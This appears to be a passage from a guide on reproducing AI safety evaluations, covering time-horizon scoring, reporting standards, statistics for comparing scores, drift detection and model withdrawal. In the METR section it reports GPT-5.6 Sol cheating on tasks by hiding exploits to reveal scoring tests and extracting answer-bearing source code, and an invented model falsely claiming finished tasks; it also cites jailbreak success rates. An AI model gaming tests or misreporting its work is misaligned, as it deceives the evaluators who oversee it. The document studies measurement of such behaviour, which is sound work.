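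Anyone can repeat this calculation from the published points and see how much it depends on the choices made. The ratio is sensitive to the earlier rate because it divides by that small number. If the earlier rate had been 0.032 rather than 0.022, the later rate would be about five times as fast instead of seven. The steep fall since February doesn't depend on the earlier rate, though it covers less than a year.

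A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could also distort the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that does this, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer cut a passage into 250 tokens and the model's average loss was 0.40, for a total loss of 100. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 225 tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total stays at 100 but the average rises to 0.44. That rise would hide about two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the acceleration look too large. But it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

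Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of code is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they have neither the code nor the base models. They can check whether the trend follows from the 13 numbers, but they have to trust OpenAI for the numbers themselves.

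Re-analysis doesn't explain why the trend changed, either. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains the jump. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, some of the steep fall is catching up and may not last. It is also unclear why two broader indexes of capability show no similar break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, but METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

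A second company's data would help. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The two companies' losses aren't directly comparable because the companies use different tokenizers and texts, but outsiders can fit the same pair of lines to Anthropic's curve to see whether and when it bends.

Redactions can leave much less evidence to work with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report did include a chart of model capability over time, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw it with different trend lines. METR had argued that a single jump did not explain the recent gains, but a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by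 a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted well. This is a legitimate check on METR's choice of trend line. However, dprkay had to guess which models some of the points represented, and the evidence that might decide between the two accounts was redacted.

### What a report must contain for a rerun

Most published results omit at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that combines scattered records of AI tests and flags missing information. For every test, they require the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, they also require the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one required field. Every agent result lacked both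 the plan and the limits.

When developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the evaluators filled in an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic fields and the developers filled in none. These figures cover public leaderboards and similar sources, where confidentiality seldom justifies leaving fields blank.

Several groups have written lists of what to report. STREAM is an earlier standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Reuel and colleagues judge that it partly covers what a report should say but does not cover detailed records of each run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends that evaluators keep those records, including the full inputs and outputs. Tests of agents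 are outside its scope, although many of its recommendations also apply to them. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook covers agents and calls for reporting the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for cheating.

The identification checklist covers the tested system. The table combines the main points of these lists about the test itself.

| What the report should state | Why a rerun needs it | Can the evaluator usually publish it? |
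|---|---|---|
| The claim: what a model can do, how well safeguards hold, or how models compare | Decides whether to copy the original harness or look for a better one | Yes |
| The questions, or how the evaluator wrote and checked them | New questions may be easier or harder | Often only the description |
| Prompt templates, temperature and output limit | Each can change the score | Usually, unless a prompt reveals how to defeat a safeguard |
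| Trials per question, and how the evaluator combined them | One success in five attempts is much easier than five in five | Yes |
| Scoring rule, including any judge model's version and instructions | The same answer may pass under one rule and fail under another | Usually, with dangerous examples removed |
| Treatment of refusals, crashes and cheating | Different treatments can produce very different scores | Yes |
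| Version of the test code | Evaluators fix faults between versions | Yes, even if the code is private |
| Uncertainty, and how the evaluator calculated it | Shows how large a difference chance could produce | Yes |

How closely an outsider should copy the test depends on the claim being checked. OpenAI recommends a shared harness, or a fixed set of them, for comparing models, and the strongest credible harness for measuring what a model can do. Someone checking that one model beats another should therefore keep the original conditions. Someone checking that a model can't do a task should first reproduce the failure and then try better tools, because a weak harness may have caused it.

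#### When the questions are secret

The test questions are the main item on these lists that conflicts with test security. Repeating a test exactly requires the original questions, but evaluators may keep them secret because the questions are dangerous or to keep them out of training data. For hazardous tests, ISED Canada recommends describing how the evaluator created and validated the test, perhaps with invented examples. It also recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions even when they aren't hazardous.

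An outsider who writes new questions from a description of a secret test is attempting a replication. If a model scores lower on the new questions, they may simply be harder. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing the secret-test score of an open-weight model, which anybody can download. If that model scores 25 per cent on both the secret and the new questions, the two sets are probably about equally hard, at least for models of that kind.

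ISED Canada also suggests giving the public the least information, trusted bodies such as governments more, and developers who need to fix problems the detailed findings. A trusted body could then run the original questions and publish only the score. But if the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer may see the questions, so the body would need the same assurances about logging that evaluators ask for before release.

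OpenAI's list has a broader exception. It makes all the details subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which a company could use to justify withholding almost anything, even the number of trials.

### One set of runs, three results: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a rerun can depend on one line of the scoring rule. METR measured the model's 50 per cent time horizon, a method described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). People with relevant skills attempt a set of software tasks, and METR records how long the successful ones take. The model attempts the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, which in simplified form is

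P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. A horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean the model works for 11 hours or reliably completes shorter tasks. The 2025 paper found that horizons for 80 per cent success were roughly five times shorter than those for 50 per cent.

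An invented example shows why cheating matters so much to this calculation. A model solves eight of ten tasks that take a human two hours. On ten tasks that take a human 32 hours, it solves two honestly, passes four by cheating and fails four. If the cheats count as failures, its success rate on the long tasks is 20 per cent and the horizon is 8 hours. Excluding the cheats leaves two successes in six attempts and gives a horizon of 13 hours. Counting them as successes raises the rate to 60 per cent and the horizon to about 100 hours. The curve then crosses 50 per cent at three times the length of the longest task, where there are no data.

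The same thing happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, on a larger scale.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work. The interval is so wide because dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

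Suppose an outsider reruns the test on the released model and reports a horizon of 60 hours, without saying how cheats were scored. That figure would seem to contradict METR's result, because it is well above the interval for METR's standard method. But it could equally be a successful reproduction, because it is well inside the interval calculated with cheating runs dropped. Running more tasks wouldn't resolve this, because even with perfect measurements the two teams might have scored cheats differently.

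Two teams using the same rule can still disagree about which runs were cheats. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Those are easy to classify, but a clever shortcut may not be, and a team that misses half the cheats will report a longer horizon. METR also thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A rerun therefore needs METR's instructions to the model as well as its scoring rule.

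The rule for handling cheating had mattered less for GPT-5.4, an earlier model. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first estimate for that model was about 13 hours and fell to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified cheats. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest of the three estimates was at least 24 times the lowest.

Readers who want to contest METR's safety conclusion need to examine more than the three figures. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Reproducing the 11.3-hour figure exactly would confirm the measurement but add little support to the safety conclusion, which METR based on other evidence.

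The human task times used to calculate time horizons are also uncertain. METR publishes the code for its time-horizon figures, and ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed the method in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may be based on a few attempts, or on an estimate if nobody succeeded. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the models' horizons by 14 per cent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

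The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. That makes sense because an error in the human times tends to shift every model's horizon in the same direction, so comparisons between models on the same tasks are safer than any single figure in hours. ErnestScribbler identified one possible exception, that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data needed to test it.

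METR has since changed the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents new measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate. But getting a different horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set won't show whether METR's June figure was right, because the tasks are different.

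### Why identical prompts give different answers

An outsider who repeats a test with the same questions and settings shouldn't expect the same transcripts. Models normally select each token partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, because the model then always selects the most probable token, but the International Network warns that outputs still vary, for example because of batching.

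Batching means the server processes requests from several customers together to save money. The size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and because computers round their results, the order affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

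Real processors keep more digits, so the differences are tiny and usually don't matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice. An agent might run a different command, see a different error message and spend the next hour on another approach.

A customer can't control who else is using the server, so even a complete report of the settings won't make a run repeatable word for word. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their minimum fields don't cover random seeds, hardware or determinism. The practical goal is to reproduce the success rate, which requires running each question several times.

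### Deciding whether two scores differ

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, reports that it answered 40 of 100 chemistry questions correctly before release. An outsider tests the released version on 100 questions of the same kind, and it answers 33 correctly. The lower score alone doesn't show that the finding failed to reproduce.

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent questions is

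√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is 4.9 percentage points for the original score and 4.7 for the new one. The outsider adds the squares of these two figures and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 6.8 points for the gap. A gap of seven points is therefore about one standard error, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 30 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 20 points, so the results are compatible with either no change or a serious decline.

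ISED Canada recommends reporting a confidence interval for almost every result. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, it gives an interval of 74 to 89 per cent. Readers who compare two models should calculate the interval for the difference between their scores instead of checking whether the separate intervals overlap, because those intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant.

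#### How many questions are enough

The outsider could have worked out in advance how many questions the comparison needed. A common target is 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With the usual 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the number of questions for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

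For scores of 40 and 33 per cent, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.221) / 0.07² ≈ 740

A test with 100 questions is far too small to find a gap of seven points reliably. Comparisons across many benchmarks can mislead for the same reason. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half the cases. But that threshold does not account for sampling error. Two properly conducted runs on separate sets of 100 questions, with scores near Heron's, would differ by more than five points almost half the time.

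#### Clustered questions

The formula assumes that each question provides independent information. Suppose the 100 questions instead come in groups of five about the same 20 experiments. A model that misunderstands an experiment will probably get several of its questions wrong. Statisticians multiply the variance by a "design effect",

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of questions in a group and *r* is how strongly their results correlate. With *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 100 questions are then worth only about 33 independent ones, and the standard error of Heron's gap rises from 6.8 points to nearly 12. Detecting a seven-point difference would take about 2,200 questions for each version, not 740. A report should therefore disclose how the evaluator grouped the questions, even if it can't disclose the questions themselves.

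#### Pairing

Giving both versions the same questions can make the comparison much more precise. Some questions are hard for almost any model, and pairing the results by question keeps differences in difficulty from adding noise. Suppose the results on the same 100 questions are as follows.

| | Released version right | Released version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-release version right** | 30 | 10 |
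| **Pre-release version wrong** | 3 | 57 |

The scores are still 40 and 33 per cent, but the versions disagree on only 13 questions. The standard error of the gap depends on those disagreements and falls to about 3.5 points. The gap is now about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a real difference. With results like these, about 200 questions would give 80 per cent power. If the two versions disagreed as often as unrelated models would, pairing wouldn't help and the outsider would still need about 740 questions.

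A paired comparison requires the original result for each question, which most reports omit. An evaluator could publish a list of question numbers marked right or wrong without revealing the questions. A trusted body that holds the questions could then rerun them and make the comparison.

#### More trials or more questions

Repeating questions reduces only the random variation that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. Suppose Heron always answers 20 of the 100 questions correctly, answers another 40 correctly half the time, and always misses the other 40. Its average score is 40 per cent. If the model and the questions stayed the same, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 4.5 points. Asking every question five times in each run would reduce that to 2 points, and a seven-point fall would then be strong evidence that something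 had changed.

But those extra trials only measure Heron's performance on the questions in the test. An outsider can use them to check whether Heron gives the same results on those questions, and would need more questions as well to find out how much chemistry Heron can do.

### Explaining a failed rerun

If a rerun gives a different result, the cause could be chance, the harness, elicitation, a change in the model or an error in the original test. Chance is the easiest to check. Suppose the outsider obtains 740 of the chemistry questions and both percentage scores stay as they were, with 296 correct answers in the original test and 244 in the rerun. The gap is now 2.8 standard errors, even without pairing the results by question, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

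To test the harness, the outsider can run an open-weight model in both the original harness and their own. The model's weights don't change, so a large difference between its two scores would have to come from the harness or the way each team runs the model. If the original harness is private, the outsider can fall back on a published score for the open-weight model. Suppose that model scores 25 per cent in the original harness and 24 per cent in the outsider's. The harness is then unlikely to be the cause of most of Heron's gap, though Heron might still depend on a feature that the weaker model doesn't use. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available.

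Poor elicitation can produce a low score even in a good harness. The outsider might have used a lower reasoning setting or a prompt that Heron misread. The International Network recommends trying prompts and settings on one set of questions and reporting the score on another, because otherwise the tester may choose a setting that scored well by chance. The outsider does this with separate practice questions, finds that Heron needs a larger token budget, and reruns the 740 questions. Heron now gets 266 right, or 36 per cent.

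The original evaluator may also have made a mistake. If the transcripts are available, the outsider should score them again with the rule used for the rerun. Suppose the original judge model passed 22 answers that contradict the answer key. Correcting those grades lowers the original score from 296 correct answers to 274, or 37 per cent of the total.

The remaining gap is one point, well within sampling error. The larger budget and the corrected scoring explain almost all of the original difference, so there is no need to assume that the developer changed the model. The outsider still can't rule out a small change without the pre-release checkpoint. But without these checks, the outsider could easily have claimed publicly, based on the seven-point gap, that the developer had weakened Heron before release.

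## Working with a hosted model that has changed or been withdrawn

An outsider who reruns a test months after the original may find that the model has changed but kept the same name, which evaluators call drift. The developer may also have withdrawn the model. Drift is easy to detect if somebody saved samples of the model's earlier answers, but after a withdrawal outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

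### What can change behind a fixed name

The developer can replace a hosted model's weights, so a customer who requests the model by an undated name gets whichever version the developer currently serves under that name. On 10 February 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to improve the style and quality of its answers.

Updates to a hosted model can reverse a safety finding. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that OpenAI can point at newer versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

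A dated snapshot is safer because the date should fix the weights, but other parts of the system can still change. In a chat application, the developer can rewrite the system prompt at any time. Stricter filters cause more refusals even if the model is the same. A company can also save money by quantizing the model (storing each weight with fewer digits), which slightly changes the answers.

A provider can redirect requests for one model to another. Google has routed API requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's changelog. Google announced the change a month ahead, but a researcher who missed the notice and ran an old script could get normal-looking answers from the wrong model.

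Sometimes a provider keeps a model but removes a setting. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. Earlier API versions still accept non-default temperatures, but only for models older than Claude 4.7. So if an evaluator publishes a result from testing a newer model at a temperature of zero before release, customers can't repeat the test under the same conditions.

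### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could ask each snapshot the same questions because OpenAI was serving both versions of each model through its API. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
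| Correct on 500 questions asking whether a number is prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Working code, exactly as delivered, for 50 easy programming problems | 52% | 10% |
| Direct answers to 100 sensitive questions it should decline | 21% | 5% |
| Direct answers to the same 100 questions with a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |
| Willing to answer 1,506 opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Correct on US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

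GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent, while GPT-4's fell. OpenAI denied making GPT-4 worse to save money, but many users already suspected it and took the paper as proof.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the test did not show that GPT-4 had got worse. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same models on 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, whether or not it was, and the June version called almost every number composite. Even when a model listed possible divisors, it usually didn't try them.

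Suppose the March version called 97.6 per cent of composites prime, just as it did with primes. It would get only 2.4 per cent of the composites right, and would score 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. If the June version called only 2.4 per cent of the numbers in either group prime, it would also score 50 per cent, so the 95-point fall on primes would not appear on the balanced test.

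The programming result has a similar weakness. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as delivered. When Chen and colleagues later removed these marks, GPT-4's score rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it acquires mostly in pretraining, from its behaviour, which developers adjust often and cheaply through fine-tuning. In their view, the study showed changed behaviour and gave no evidence of lost ability, and they are right about the primes. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a digit puzzle, counting the "happy numbers" in a range. With an instruction to reason step by step, its score fell from 83.6 per cent in March to 35.2 per cent in June. Without that instruction, it rose from 27 to 32 per cent. Most of the loss therefore occurred because the instruction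 stopped working, and another prompt might have restored the old score.

Many safety findings concern a model's behaviour, which can change between versions. When one jailbreak prompt asked GPT-4 to play an amoral chatbot, the model gave direct answers 78% of the time in March but only 31% in June. Anyone checking the March figure on the June version would have failed to reproduce it, even though it was correct. The June result also would not show that GPT-4 had lost the harmful information.

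Chen and colleagues also measured how much each version's answers varied from run to run, a control that many comparisons lack. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27 per cent of the opinion questions in June than in March. When asked the same questions twice, the March version changed its answer to 2.8 per cent of them and the June version to 7 per cent, so the difference between versions was clearly larger than the run-to-run variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises this study and several later ones for not establishing how small a change they could have detected.

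### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Comparing scores can miss a lot of drift, so comparing the answers themselves is a more sensitive check. On the medical questions, GPT-4's score fell by about four points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a four-step statistical test for comparing an endpoint with a reference. An endpoint is the address to which customers send prompts for a particular model. The reference can be published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

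1. **Collect reference samples.** Choose a set of prompts and save several answers to each.

2. **Collect new samples** from the endpoint, with the same prompts and settings.

3. **Measure the distance between the two sets.** The similarity of two answers is the share of positions at which they have the same token. The distance is the average similarity within the saved answers, plus the average similarity within the new ones, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. With several prompts, average the distances.

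4. **Run a permutation test.** Mix the saved and new answers together, divide them at random into two groups, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If hardly any random division gives a distance as large as the real one, the two sets probably come from different distributions.

Suppose somebody asked Heron, the invented model, one yes-or-no question four times in May and saved three yeses and a no. In December the same endpoint gives one yes and three noes. Three of the six possible pairs match within each set, so the similarity there is 0.5. Between the sets, 6 of the 16 pairs match, which is 0.375. The distance is

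0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25

There are 70 ways to divide these eight answers into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a distance of at least 0.25. Chance alone would produce a distance this large about half the time, so the test has not detected a change. With 20 answers on each date in the same proportions, only about 0.4 per cent of random divisions would give a distance as large as the real one, and we could conclude that Heron had almost certainly changed.

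#### How well the test works

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on five open-weight models that they had altered by quantizing the weights or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own model's text. The models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the test's median power, or chance of detecting an alteration, was 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

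The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. It could detect fine-tuning on computer code even when the test used Wikipedia text. Harmless prompts can therefore reveal changes that a developer made for unrelated purposes, which is useful to anyone who can't publish dangerous prompts.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. If every endpoint had used those weights unchanged, the test, with its 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would have flagged only one or two. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of the released weights than a different model's would have.

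#### Cheaper monitoring

An audit costs under a dollar, but finding out when a model changed requires repeating it often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) estimates that hourly monitoring with Gao's test would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for its own method. This method requests a single token and records the probabilities the model assigned, which change slightly whenever the model does. It needs an API that returns those probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access.

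The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, about theirs. Neither would share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, so a model with public weights may not stay the same wherever it runs. This doesn't show that closed models are more stable, because the method can't monitor endpoints that don't return probabilities.

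*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that problem with B3IT, a method that needs only the model's text output. B3IT first finds "border inputs", prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two possible next tokens. A tiny change to the model can shift that split noticeably, so a few one-token answers are enough to detect the change. On a benchmark of deliberately small changes, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. If the same saving applied to the $146, hourly monitoring would cost about $5 a year.

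None of these tests can identify the cause of a difference, because new weights, a new filter and lower precision may look alike from outside. Even if a test detects no difference, the model may still respond differently to prompts that nobody tried. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, using Gao's test and a fingerprinting tool that guesses a model's identity from its answers. According to both methods, the models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's own. But the paper warns that a pass does not prove that a reseller is supplying the advertised model. Anyone who reruns a safety test through a reseller should check the endpoint first.

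#### Somebody has to save the reference

A tester can generate reference answers from an open-weight model at any time, but once a closed model has changed or been withdrawn, the only possible reference is the answers it gave earlier. If nobody saved them, no statistical method can make up for the loss. *ChatLog* (2023) shows the value of keeping records. It reports that ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58 per cent in March to 48 per cent in April. On a test of recognising emotions, its score rose from 25 per cent in June to 29 per cent in July and was back at 25 per cent in September. Someone who had tested it only in June and September would have seen no change.

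Pre-release evaluators are in the best position to save samples, because they have the model before anyone else. Heron's evaluator could have collected 250 short continuations of Wikipedia articles in March 2026 and compared them with another 250 from the released version in May. METR had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it tested was the version OpenAI launched. A similar comparison would have given METR some evidence of its own, if the system prompt and filters were the same both times.

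The contract could still prevent the evaluator from publishing the comparison. Under the excerpts OpenAI has published, all outputs of a non-public model are confidential, even harmless ones. If the samples matched, the evaluator could argue that the tested version was now public and report the match. If they didn't, the tested checkpoint would probably still be non-public, and the evaluator might need permission to mention the mismatch. Evaluators should negotiate the right to publish this comparison before they start testing.

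### When the developer withdraws the model

#### Codex

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex three days later. Codex, a code-writing model based on GPT-3, had been available as a free, limited beta since 2021. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a post on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog AI Snake Oil, counted 96 computer-science preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts. Some of those may have discussed Codex without using it, but the count also left out papers that appeared elsewhere or didn't name Codex in the abstract.

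OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement for Codex. GPT-3.5 performed worse in some settings, and because it was a different model, researchers couldn't use it to check whether an old Codex result was right.

After complaints, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI hadn't realised how much people liked Codex and would keep supporting it for researchers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported. Researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI decided who qualified. According to AI Snake Oil, it was unclear who counted as a researcher, how long a decision would take, or how long the "limited period" of access would last. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the main Codex model a second time, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024. Researchers presumably lost access then, about nine months after the public did.

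OpenAI has since also retired the four snapshots that Chen and colleagues compared: both versions of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and the June version in October 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor settled the argument about prime numbers by asking the same models new questions, which the public can no longer do.

#### How much warning outsiders get

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. It doesn't always keep this promise. On 14 October 2026, it gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027. This was soon criticised in a thread on OpenAI's community forum as less than the required notice.

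Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. In an older version of its policy, *Model Deprecations*, it promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed that each model would be available for at least a year after launch. The current policy still lists an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after launch, but the date is tentative.

Google announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access on its cloud platform a month before that date. On the Gemini API, the notice can be shorter. On 1 December 2026, Google announced that it would redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Redirecting requests is convenient for businesses that want their software to keep running, but it is worse for researchers than Anthropic's practice of letting requests for a retired model fail.

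Several models whose pre-release tests earlier sections described have already gone or will go soon.

| Model | Launch | Notice of withdrawal | End of ordinary API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | February 2025 | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 22 April 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
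| o3 | April 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |

These dates apply to the developers' own APIs. The chat applications have separate schedules. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it in the API (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon sets its own dates for Claude models on Bedrock, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages, so a model may still be available there after Anthropic has retired it. A careful tester would compare such an endpoint's answers with saved ones before relying on it.

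Sixty days is enough time to rerun an automated test, but not if the researcher hears about the withdrawal late, has to raise money or needs to write new questions.

### Keeping the weights and keeping access

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons, including the value of research on past models and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no similar promise.

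Preserving a model's weights is worthwhile because nobody can repeat a test once they are lost. But Anthropic hasn't promised to let outsiders use the weights it preserves. It says that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, and that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, outside researchers can't send prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though its weights still exist.

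Anthropic's promise also doesn't clearly cover the models that matter most for confidential findings. An early checkpoint that an outside evaluator tested for a week, or a helpful-only version made for testing, is not a public release and usually isn't in significant internal use. If Heron's developer had made the same promise, it would have to keep the May release but could delete the March checkpoint that the evaluator tested. Repeating a test exactly also requires the system prompt, the filters and the software that ran the model, as well as the weights. A better commitment would preserve all of these for every version that produced a published safety result.

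Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat application, and to others by request on the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant these requests liberally, but doesn't commit it to offering the same access to other models. Anthropic picked Opus 3 partly because users were fond of it, but a model with a disputed safety record might be a better choice for science.

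### What to do when the model has gone

Suppose Heron's developer withdraws the May version in 2027. A published report found that this version falsely claimed to have finished 36 of 300 programming tasks, or 12 per cent. An outsider who doubts the figure has four options and should try them in the order given, because each supports a weaker conclusion than the one before.

#### Ask for research access

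If the developer agrees to restore the original model, an outsider can reproduce the test on it. The outsider should still compare the model's answers with saved samples, in case the developer has restored a slightly different version. The developer can't restore a checkpoint it has deleted, and it decides who may test its product.

Existing programmes mostly don't provide access to withdrawn models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in API credits, but only for publicly available models. The credits can also arrive too late, because OpenAI reviews applications every three months and makes the grant four to six weeks after a review ends. A researcher who learned on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o would be shut down could have applied in time for the December review, but would probably have received the credits around the day of the shutdown or after it.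 OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity for a retired model in some cases, which suits a large company better than a university group.

#### Use saved transcripts

The outsider can re-analyze the 300 transcripts to correct the scoring, find flaws in the task or check whether the published conclusion was too strong. Re-analysis can't show how the model would have behaved with a different prompt, and the outsider has to trust that the transcripts are genuine and complete.

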